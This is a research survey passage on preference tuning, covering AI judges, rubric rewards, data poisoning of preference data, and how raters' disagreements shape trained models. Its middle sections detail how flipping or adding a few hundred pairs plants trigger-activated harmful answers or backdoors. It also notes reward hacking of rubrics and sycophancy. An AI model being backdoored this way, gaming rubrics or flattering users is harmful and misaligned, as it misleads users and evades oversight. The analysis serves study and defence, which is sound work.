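In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an AI judge to label each new pair of responses during online DPO. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the method also works with other losses, including IPO. Guo and colleagues report that people preferred the results to those of offline methods and RLHF, and that changing the judge's instructions changed its feedback.

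The procedure has no reward model trained on human choices for the task, but the judge serves the same function. The judge can also influence the policy in ways the instruction doesn't specify. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* attributes nearly all the improvement from training on AI feedback to the common practice of having a weaker model write the supervised examples and a stronger one judge the answers. If so, part of the benefit came from giving the policy access to a better model, regardless of the instruction.

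Guo and colleagues used a general language model as the judge, but by 2025 researchers were training judges specifically to follow written criteria. An ordinary reward model learns one standard from its preference pairs, so it ranks the same two answers the same way for a customer service bot that should be brief and a research assistant that should be thorough. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a model that takes a written principle, a prompt and several answers, explains its reasoning, and then scores and ranks the answers. Its 200 principles covered content, structure, tone, logic and style.

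To test reward models that follow written principles, Yu and colleagues combined 50 principles with prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, and had ten language models write answers. Four strong language models ranked the answers, and an algorithm extracted the parts of the ranking on which most of them agreed. Two people then checked every ranking, and the researchers kept only those both considered valid. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to about 31,800 preference pairs. Yu and colleagues report that existing reward models did poorly on principles they had not seen, while their own model adapted without retraining. They also used their model to train a policy with written principles as the only guidance, and report improvements in safety and helpfulness.

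The benchmark provides limited evidence about control because language models produced its rankings and people could only accept or reject them. A high score therefore shows that a judge applies a principle much as other language models do, which may not be how the person who wrote it meant it to be applied.

### From rules to rubrics

Most current work on written criteria uses rubrics, lists of requirements for a good answer. This work extends the approach of Mu and colleagues from refusals to tasks such as medicine and science. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer. It sorts the criteria into essential facts, important reasoning, optional extras and common pitfalls, and gives each a weight. A judge checks the policy's answer against the criteria, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on the result. *RUBAS*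 (2026) applies the idea to the safety of AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of the scores for each criterion. Wu and colleagues used the same calculation, but their scores came from three specially trained reward models. In the rubric approach, one general judge gives all the scores, so a developer can add a criterion by writing a sentence.

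Weighted sums cause problems here too. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the correct dose of a drug, 3 for explaining the choice and 2 for listing side effects. An answer with only the correct dose gets 5 points, and so does an answer with a good explanation and a list of side effects but the wrong dose. Whoever wrote the rubric may have considered the dose essential, but under the sum, other points can make up for getting it wrong. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that different patterns of success can get the same total, and replace the sum with a statistical model, of a kind used to score exams, that estimates an answer's quality from the whole pattern of met and unmet criteria. With a policy of 4 billion parameters, this raised the average score across four sets of tasks by 1.7 points over GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning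 method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) uses the criteria to identify abilities the policy lacks and direct training toward them. It reports gains of up to 7.4 points over the starting model on science questions.

In a small experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model of 4 billion parameters on about 320 prompts, each with around seven criteria written by experts. The judge cost about $12 for the whole run. On 81 other prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to pick the best of ten checkpoints. The training score rose for three passes through the data and then fell.

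Rubrics don't remove the risk of over-optimization either, since they reward only the qualities they list. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* describes reward hacking as overfitting to a particular rubric, so that the policy learns to satisfy the listed criteria without improving in the way they were meant to capture.

### Preferences or instructions

When a judge model supplies the labels, the person who writes its instruction has much of the control that raters have in ordinary preference training. The more detailed the instruction, the more control the writer has. Mu and colleagues criticize earlier methods that told a model to choose the less harmful response, because this left the model to decide what counts as harmful. The people who trained the judge, and those whose preferences it learned from, then influence the result even though they took no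 part in the project. A specific rule, such as requiring a short apology, leaves the judge less to decide.

Instruction writers also had influence when people did the labelling, as with InstructGPT, but raters fill gaps in the instructions with their own assumptions. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some raters favored answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. When a model is the judge, its labels will also reflect assumptions, and if it labels every answer, there will be no other raters whose labels could differ.

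Human judgments can still determine which instructions a developer uses if people supply the known answers used to select them. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), researchers had language models write principles before judging responses, which barely improved the models' accuracy. They then kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts on examples with known answers. With these, accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons rose from 75.9 to 77.8 percent for one judge and from 64.0 to 68.0 percent for another.

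An expert could also correct the judge during training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tests a design in which an expert comments on a few answers and a cheaper model uses those comments to score the rest. The policy and the judge were both Claude Haiku 4.5, and the task was to plan experiments in alignment research. Since the expert was also a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, the study can't show how well the method would transfer a person's intentions to the policy.

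Mu and colleagues still provide the closest direct comparison between raters and instructions, because their annotators and their grader worked from the same policy. The model trained on the annotators' ratings refused 15 percent of safe requests, while the one trained with rules refused 3 percent. When the team could describe the behavior it wanted precisely, written rules worked better than preference labels. The evaluators belonged to the team that had set the goal, so the result is good evidence of how much control rule writers have, but it doesn't show whether users would have chosen the same balance.

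## How many preference pairs it takes to move a model

Security researchers have produced some of the best measurements of how much data it takes to change a model's behavior. To find out what a dishonest rater could do, they alter a known share of the preference pairs, which they call *data poisoning*, then train a model on the result and measure how its behavior changes. Someone supplying honest preferences would need just as much data to change a model, so the results are useful to them too.

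Theoretical and experimental results seem to conflict on which method needs fewer pairs. According to a 2025 theorem, DPO can need many times as many pairs as RLHF to reach a distant goal. In one experiment, however, DPO needed only an eighth as many pairs as PPO.

### A theorem about adding pairs

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study a supplier who wants to impose one particular policy, the *target*. (Several of them also compared the two methods' error bounds in 2024.) The supplier can add pairs to an existing dataset but can't change the ones already there, and wants to add as few as possible. Let $n_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ be the smallest number of added pairs that brings a DPO-trained policy within a small tolerance of the target, and $n_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ the smallest number for RLHF. They prove that DPO needs at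 least $\kappa$ times as many:

$$n_{\mathrm{DPO}}\;\ge\;\kappa\, n_{\mathrm{RLHF}},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\lambda\,(D-\sqrt{\epsilon'})^2-\xi N}{\lambda W^2+2NW}$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the target's parameters and the reference model's, $N$ is the number of existing pairs, and $W$ is the size of the parameters of a reward whose best policy is the target. The constant $\xi$ is about 0.28, and $\epsilon'$ accounts for the tolerance. Both methods in this analysis have a penalty of strength $\lambda$, separate from $\beta$. In DPO the penalty pulls the policy's parameters toward the reference model's, and in RLHF it keeps the reward model's parameters small.

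DPO can need more pairs because this penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model, and the pull grows as the policy moves further away. The extra pairs are needed to counteract it. In RLHF, the pairs only have to train the reward model, and reinforcement learning then changes the policy without using any more pairs.

Nika and colleagues correctly conclude that DPO becomes harder to steer relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the reference model, but $W$ usually grows with the distance too, so $\kappa$ levels off. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, a reward with $W=\beta D$ produces the target. With no existing pairs and no tolerance, $\kappa$ is then $1/\beta^2$ at every distance, or 100 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Existing pairs lower $\kappa$, as the next table shows.

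| Distance $D$ | $\kappa$ when $N/\lambda$ is 10 | $\kappa$ when $N/\lambda$ is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | bound is empty |
| 5 | 2.2 | bound is empty |
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.4 |

*Arithmetic on the formula, with $\beta$ at 0.1, shared features, and no allowance for tolerance or rounding.*

The bound is uninformative when $\lambda(D-\sqrt{\epsilon'})^2$ is no larger than $\xi N$, because $\kappa$ is then zero or negative and any number of pairs satisfies it. This happens when the target is close to the reference model or the existing dataset is large. Nika and colleagues consider this a mild restriction, since a target worth imposing usually differs a lot from the reference model. When $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1, DPO could still be the easier method to steer. A value of 0.4, for example, means only that DPO needs at least 40 percent as many pairs as RLHF.

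The result also depends heavily on $\lambda$. Rafailov and colleagues' original DPO loss has no such penalty, so $\lambda$ is zero and the bound is always empty. With $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and about 42,500 pairs, as in the experiments below, $\kappa$ doesn't exceed 1 until the distance reaches about 8,600.

Nika and colleagues make other assumptions that are just as far from practice. They assume that rewards are linear in their features, that the logarithms of the policy's probabilities are too, apart from a normalizing term, and that training always finds the exact optimum. They also assume that the supplier knows the existing data and the training method completely, and can produce a pair with any combination of features the plan requires. They say it isn't clear whether such a supplier could succeed with more general models.

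### The 0.5 percent result

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, tested DPO on three models with about seven billion parameters each. They used 42,537 of Anthropic's preference pairs on harmlessness and reversed the preference in some of them. Most tests aimed to make the model give harmful answers only when the prompt contained a certain phrase, called a *trigger*. They report that altering 0.5 percent of the pairs (about 212) was enough to elicit harmful answers with DPO, whereas PPO required at least 4 percent (about 1,700).

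The 0.5 percent figure applies only to pairs the researchers selected for their influence. Altering a random 0.5 percent of pairs had almost no effect.

| Model | 0.5% at random | 0.5% selected | 1% selected | 4% at random | 4% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 6.22 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 5.98 |

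*Results of Pathmanathan and colleagues after five passes through the data. Higher scores mean that the trigger made answers more harmful, according to a reward model trained on unaltered pairs.*

Only the Llama 2 results support the claim that a selected 0.5 percent of pairs has as much effect as a random 4 percent, and even there the match is closer in GPT-4's ratings (3.42 against 3.43 on a five-point scale) than in the table. On the other two models, the selected 0.5 percent had about half the effect of the random 4 percent. It would be safer to make the claim for 1 percent. The benefit of selection also depends on the number of training passes. After two passes on Llama 2, GPT-4 rated the answers nearly the same with a selected 0.5 percent (2.09) as with a random 0.5 percent (1.99).

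Without a trigger, the same kind of change took far more data. On Mistral 7B, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to alter 25 percent of the pairs, more than 10,000, to match the effect of altering 50 percent at random. The 25 percent figure is more relevant to a supplier who wants to change the model's behavior on every prompt.

### Why the comparison does not isolate the reward model

The PPO figure comes from a different study, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), which used the same Anthropic data and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but its own training setup. The study found that about 5 percent was required, though less was enough if training ran for more passes or the goal was limited to one harmful topic. So 5 percent is not a fixed threshold for PPO, just as 0.5 percent is not one for DPO.

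Rando and Tramèr's most informative result is about the reward model, the step between the preference data and the policy. Altering 0.5 percent of the pairs cut its accuracy at picking the safer of two answers from 75 to 44 percent when the trigger was present, which is worse than guessing. At 4 percent, accuracy fell to about 30 percent. A few hundred pairs were therefore enough to corrupt the reward model, but they found it surprisingly hard to transfer the effect to the policy.

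They attribute this to the two stages of training. A supplier can choose which of two answers to mark as better, but has no say over what the policy writes during reinforcement learning. If the policy rarely writes a harmful answer, the corrupted reward model rarely gets the chance to reward one. More altered pairs help in two ways, because the reward model favors harmful answers by a wider margin and more of the prompts used for PPO contain the trigger. (This assumes that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages.)

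This is weaker evidence than it looks that a reward model reduces a small supplier's influence. In tests by Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO also needed about 4 to 5 percent when they picked the pairs at random, even though it has no second stage. They also compared the two methods with 10 percent of the pairs altered at random, and the results were similar. To make the comparison fair, they gave DPO two passes, and the reward model and PPO one pass each.

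That side-by-side test is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, but it was run at 10 percent, about twice what either method seems to need. Both may have been well past the point where the model picks up the behavior, so they could still differ at 2 percent despite similar results at 10 percent.

DPO's remaining apparent weakness is its sensitivity to selected pairs. Rando and Tramèr had also tried selecting pairs, but found that this affected the reward model little more than random choice did. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that two-stage training makes PPO resistant to selection, but they left the search for the pairs that would influence PPO most to later work. They also found that the most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models, so there is little reason to expect pairs selected for one method to work on another.

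Baumann (2024), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, applies the trigger test to DPO, IPO and two related methods and questions how robust they are. Baumann also relies on earlier results for the comparison with RLHF, so that comparison has the same difficulty.

### The same share with very different effects

The same percentage of altered preference data can affect models very differently. In *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained 22 models with DPO after altering 3 percent of a preference dataset so that a trigger would make the model mention a particular brand or political subject. Averaged over four such subjects, the rate of mentions rose by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B.

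Results varied just as much within one model. Llama 2 7B mentioned Starbucks 95 points more often but Tesla only 4 points more often. Larger models were not consistently harder to influence. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average effect rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of altered pairs from 0.01 to 5 percent. They found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises linearly with the share, and conclude that even a little altered data can change a model dramatically. But their fitted lines suggest something more like a threshold, with almost no effect at small shares. For Tesla in Llama 3 8B, the fitted mention rate is 0.1 percent when 0.5 percent of the pairs are altered, 4.5 percent when 3 percent are, and 79 percent when 5 percent are.

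The effect also depends on the goal. In a second set of tests, Fu and colleagues altered 5 percent of the pairs to try to make the model worse in one respect when the trigger was present. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while honesty never fell by more than 12.

The effects also spread to cases outside the data. When altered pairs made Llama 3 8B unhelpful on prompts dated 2024 or 2025, its helpfulness score on those prompts fell from about 63 to 27. The score was nearly as low on prompts dated 2026 and 2027, which appeared in none of the pairs, but was normal for 2020 and 2021.

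In a comparison of five training methods on Llama 2 7B, the average drop in helpfulness and harmlessness was 30 points with DPO and 23 with IPO, the smallest of the five. Fu and colleagues think IPO did better partly because it overfits less, which is consistent with its built-in limit on the reward gap. But rDPO, a version of DPO designed to handle wrong labels, gave almost no protection, with a drop of 29 points. The comparison didn't include a method with a separate reward model, so we can't tell from it whether one would have helped.

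### Votes from ordinary users

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked how much an ordinary user could influence a model by writing prompts and voting answers up or down. Unlike raters and developers, such a user has no privileged access to the training data, and can't write the answers, which always come from the model. The researchers simulated the votes and trained Zephyr 7B on them with KTO, which doesn't need preference pairs.

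The main dataset had 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the malicious user. One goal was to make the model treat an invented animal as real. The model chose the false claim in 5 percent of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51 or 65 percent afterward, depending on the version of the test. Since the developer updates one model for all users, the malicious user's votes would have changed the answers everyone gets. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same, so a routine check would not have caught the change.

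On open-ended questions, however, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and about invented financial news, even when 40 percent of 5,000 examples came from the malicious user. Getting the false claim into 16 percent of open-ended answers took 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000. By contrast, only 200 examples were enough to make the model write code with a known security flaw in 60 percent of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a behavior the model already has is easier than contradicting facts it has learned.

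They also found that the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial headline 73 percent of the time, up from 34 percent without any malicious examples. They attribute this to the malicious votes all pushing in one direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and do little to cancel them.

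The researchers repeated the first experiment with DPO, using the same data, and report figures of 11 percent for multiple-choice questions and 5 percent for open-ended ones. They call this comparable to KTO and conclude that the weakness doesn't depend on the loss function. But even if the 11 percent is an increase over the original model, it is much smaller than KTO's increase of 46 to 60 points. The replication is therefore weak evidence that a user could steer a DPO-trained model this way. It provides no evidence about RLHF, because neither experiment used a reward model.

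### Flipped labels and added pairs

Altering an existing pair has more effect than adding a new one. Suppose 60 votes favor answer A and 40 favor answer B. For B to win, a supplier must either add 21 votes for B or flip 11 from A to B. *PoisonBench* and the study by Pathmanathan and colleagues alter existing pairs, while the theorem of Nika and colleagues covers only added ones.

Two papers address this difference. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites the theory of Nika and colleagues as evidence that misleading a model may require adding many pairs, then analyzes flipped labels under DPO. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes defenses. It uses the fact that flipping a pair's label changes that pair's contribution to the DPO update by the same amount throughout training.

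This is easy to check for the linear policies in such proofs. Let $m$ be the preferred answer's lead in implicit reward, and $\Delta\psi$ its features minus the other answer's. The pair contributes $\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Delta\psi$ to the parameter update, or $-\beta\,\sigma(m)\,\Delta\psi$ if its label is flipped. Since $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$, the two contributions differ by $\beta\,\Delta\psi$, whatever the value of $m$. An ordinary pair's contribution shrinks as the model learns it and $m$ grows, but the difference made by a flip stays the same size.

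Flipping labels at random does less harm in principle, because the errors don't all push the model in the same direction. If everyone prefers A and 10 percent of the labels are flipped, 90 percent still favor A. The fitted reward gap becomes 2.2 instead of growing without limit, so the model should move in the same direction but not as far. But when each pair has only one label, DPO can fit a wrong label as closely as a right one. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested random flips of up to 30 percent and describes plain DPO as highly sensitive to them. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), DPO and a related method, SimPO, got worse faster than versions built to resist errors.

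The alternatives in these two papers are other direct methods. The results show that DPO follows wrong labels closely, but they don't show whether a separate reward model trained on the same labels would follow them less. The newer work has therefore improved on DPO, but it hasn't settled how DPO compares with RLHF.

### Whether theory and experiment conflict

The theorem and the 0.5 percent result can both be right because they address different questions. Nika and colleagues ask how many pairs a supplier must add to make a model match one exact policy on every prompt. Pathmanathan and colleagues altered existing pairs, wanted harmful answers only after a trigger, and counted any harmful answer as a success. The theorem also assumes a penalty that the original DPO loss doesn't have. Neither result shows how a reward model changes a supplier's influence in an ordinary training run.

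The number of pairs needed may depend on how many other pairs bear on the same behavior, which would help explain why the experiments differ. The ordinary pairs in Anthropic's data contain no trigger, so they don't directly contradict the altered pairs that do, and altering a few percent of the data is enough. Without a trigger, the altered pairs contradict tens of thousands of others, and a quarter of the data or more must be altered. The same reasoning may explain why 10,000 ordinary examples on other subjects barely diluted 100 malicious ones about financial news. In the theory for RLHF, the number of added pairs likewise depends on how well the existing data agree with the target, and it is zero if they already lead there.

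A fair test of the reward model would train the same starting language model with both methods on the same set of altered pairs, raising the altered share in small steps. It would also need a third arm that uses a reward model to label new answers but trains on them with the DPO loss, as Swamy and colleagues did for summaries. Otherwise, any difference could come from PPO rather than the reward model.

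### Influence for one supplier is exposure for the rest

If a few hundred pairs can move a model, a small group with a legitimate goal can steer it, and so can anyone else whose choices enter the data. InstructGPT used about 40 contractors. If they divided the work evenly, each supplied about 2.5 percent of the rankings, and two acting together would have reached the 5 percent that Rando and Tramèr found sufficient.

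The trigger experiments assume that the dishonest rater also controls the prompt, as raters did for Anthropic's dataset. Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer could have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. A lone dishonest rater could then no longer plant a trigger and would have to change the model's behavior without one, which is much harder.

Inspecting the reward model, one of the advantages of RLHF, helps less with deliberate tampering than with honest mistakes. In Rando and Tramèr's tests, reward models kept their accuracy on ordinary examples even with 10 percent of the data altered, so a developer would have to test them on prompts containing the trigger to detect the tampering. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several standard filters for suspicious training data, and none reliably found the altered pairs.

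Restraints on training limit anyone who supplies preference pairs, whether honest or not. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO was harder to corrupt with a higher $\beta$, which holds the policy closer to the reference model. With a higher $\beta$, an honest supplier would also need more pairs to produce the same change. Adding data from other people protects the model only if some of it concerns the behavior an attacker is trying to change.

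## Whose preferences the trained model follows

Honest raters also disagree with each other, and training usually turns their combined choices into one model for everybody. Whose preferences that model follows depends on who the raters are, which answers they see, and how training combines their choices.

### How much people differ

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to describe ideal language model behavior in their own words and rate the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. They then asked each participant to have six conversations with models, four of them about values or controversial subjects. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models replied to the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the favorite. The researchers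 gave no guidelines on what makes a good reply, whereas OpenAI had given InstructGPT's raters detailed ones.

The ranking of the 21 models differed between groups of participants. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, because samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings. People in different places also asked about different things, but participants who asked practically the same question still disagreed about the replies. Participants in the US sample would choose even the most popular model only 45 percent of the time when shown it with three others.

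Kirk and colleagues also simulated small groups choosing a model for everyone. Groups of 10 or 20 people picked a worse model for the population more often than groups of 100. A group of 100 white Americans did slightly better for the whole population than a representative group of the same size, but worse for people who were not white. The groups chose between finished models, so the simulation measures the effect of selecting raters but not the effects of training.

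*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of this kind, covering 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as travel recommendations, that differed along two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from secular to traditional values, and the other from self-expression to "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security. Most people were near the middle, but in every country a substantial number fell clearly into each of the four combinations, so a separate model for each country would still miss many people's preferences. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were secular and favored self-expression, and they matched only 41 percent of people's preference scores.

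### Choices limited by the answers on offer

Raters can choose only among the answers they see. Developers usually generate these by sampling a model several times. Zhang and colleagues found that four answers sampled this way included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 percent of the time. When they instead asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60 and 53 percent.

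To test whether this affects training, the researchers took the PRISM prompts and had GPT-4o mark which answer came closer to a chosen value. They then trained Llama models on the results with several methods, including DPO and GRPO. Models trained on ordinary samples expressed the value more strongly than the original model about as often as chance would predict, and so did models trained on PRISM's own answers, which came from 21 models. Models trained on the deliberately varied answers did so around 70 to 90 percent of the time.

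GRPO got its rewards from the same judge that labelled the pairs, so the experiment did not test a reward model trained on people's choices. But if reinforcement learning fails even with a judge that was given the goal, it is unlikely to do better with a reward model that has to infer the goal from near-identical answers.

Zhang and colleagues used varied answers to build *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The dataset records who made each choice, and at least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts.

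### What raters' choices reward

Raters may reward something they didn't intend, even when the right answers are among the choices. In PRISM, the qualities people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply.

The best-studied case is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They used these features to predict which answer human raters had preferred. The predictions were right for 71.3 percent of new pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Matching the user's views was consistently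 one of the best predictors, but its effect was modest. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

However, agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid before grading how much the answers agreed with it. Across three datasets, preferred answers agreed more on average, but ties were the most common result, and the pattern varied by dataset.

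| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

*Results of Bhattacharjee and colleagues: how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.*

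The results weaken the claim that raters generally want flattery, though Chatbot Arena's visitors did favor it when users were wrong about moral questions. The datasets differ in their raters, instructions and answers, so the comparison can't show which of these made Community Alignment less sycophantic. Meta's researchers built that dataset and also ran this study. Rewarding agreement could cause problems even when the user's claim is valid, because the model may learn to agree in general.

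Sharma and colleagues could only find the features they had thought to list. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to discover features instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks down the difference between two answers into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

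In Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 14 percentage points. The raters may have wanted concrete help, but a model could learn from their choices never to admit doubt. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that annotators seemed to reject these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A model trained on these choices might still avoid the subject when it is relevant.

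The researchers also found that preference datasets contradict each other. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 31 percentage points, often because the other answer provided something harmful, whereas Anthropic's raters preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. Developers who mix the two datasets are therefore training on conflicting preferences. Reversing the labels of 1,000 Arena pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. The researchers didn't train a language model with the corrected reward model, so the effect on an assistant's behavior is unknown. The corrected labels could also be used for DPO.

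### Sixty slight preferences and forty strong ones

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B. A is better by 1 point for 60 of them, and B is better by 5 points for the other 40. The average advantage of A is $0.6\times 1-0.4\times 5=-1.4$ points, so B serves the group better. But if everyone picks the answer they like more, the dataset contains 60 votes for A and 40 for B.

A reward model trained on these votes scores A higher by $\ln(60/40)$, or 0.41. If both answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy then gives A 98 percent of the time. DPO leads to the same policy, because its loss is lowest when A's implicit reward is 0.41 higher. The labels don't record the 1 or the 5, so neither method can use them, and 40 people almost always get an answer they strongly dislike.

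The labels can give some information about how strong people's preferences are if people sometimes pick the answer they like less. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people do this often when their preference is slight and hardly ever when it is strong, so the votes of a majority with a slight preference partly cancel out. Tripling the gap between how much each person likes the two answers keeps the ratio of slight to strong preferences the same but makes everyone choose more consistently.

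| How raters choose | Votes for A | A's lead in reward | A's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, gaps of 1 and 5 points | 44% | −0.24 | 9% |
| Bradley-Terry, gaps of 3 and 15 points | 57% | 0.29 | 95% |
| Always the answer they like more | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |

*Arithmetic on the formulas, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and both answers equally likely at the start.*

B is better on average in every row, but training leads to it only when raters are inconsistent enough, so more careful raters would make the outcome worse.

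One objection is that points can't be compared between people, so nobody can say that the minority's 5 outweighs the majority's 1. On that view, counting votes is fairer, and training on them gives the right result. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the scores from their slider are less comparable between people than simple choices are. But developers who accept majority rule should still know that they are using it, and that a low $\beta$ gives a narrow majority almost complete control of the answers.

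### How a third answer changes the winner

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data, such as which group a rater belongs to. When raters have different hidden contexts, how training ranks two answers also depends on which other answers the raters compare.

Suppose the developer adds a third answer, C. The 60 people rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A. Everyone always picks the answer they like more, and the dataset includes every pair equally often. A still beats B in 60 percent of comparisons and also beats C in 60 percent, so it wins 60 percent on average. B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so it wins 70 percent on average. The reward model now scores B about 0.3 higher than A, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the policy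 gives B about 95 percent of the time, even though the 60 people still prefer A to B.

The reason is that, at the best fit, the number of wins the reward model predicts for each answer equals the number it actually has:

$$\sum_j \sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_j p_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that answer $i$ wins against answer $j$. The left side grows with $r_i$, so the rewards rank the answers by their average share of wins. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. The implicit rewards of a sufficiently flexible policy trained with DPO satisfy the same equations. So under either method, whoever picks the candidate answers can change which answer ranks first.

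*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) simulated types of users who differed in how they valued answers arranged along a line. The policy with the best average reward favored answers near −10 and 10, but DPO favored answers near 0, largely in line with the Borda count. The researchers then corrected DPO with an estimate of how much preferences varied between users. At full strength, the correction made DPO favor answers near −10 and 10, as the best policy did. The estimate required training an additional model. The simulation had only a small set of possible answers.

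Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a method can fall short in the worst case. The *distortion* of a method is the best achievable average value to users divided by the average value they get from the trained policy, so a distortion of 4 means that users might get a quarter of what was possible. Each user follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own. Let $s$ be how consistently users choose the answer they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in DPO.)

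For large $s$, both RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about $s$, even without a KL penalty. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with $s$ or have no limit, depending on how the developer samples the pairs. *Nash learning* guarantees a distortion of about $s/2$, the lowest that any method can guarantee. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy.

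These are worst cases and don't show how much users lose in practice. Nash learning can't recover the strength of preferences from votes either. With the consistent voters above, it would choose A whether or not C was included, because A beats each of the others, even though B is better on average. The same lower bound applies to both RLHF and DPO, so removing the reward model doesn't solve the problem.

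### Whether a reward model helps with disagreement

A reward model trained on pooled choices doesn't reveal disagreement among raters, because two opposed groups look the same as careless raters under the Bradley-Terry model. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices generally aren't enough to identify the different types of raters, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers.

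Still, preference pairs can show how people differ if the dataset records who made each choice. Movva and colleagues used the annotator labels in Community Alignment to estimate how much each feature's effect varied between people, assuming that these effects follow a bell curve. People disagreed most about formatting. Overall, annotators strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. The researchers did this without training a reward model or a policy.

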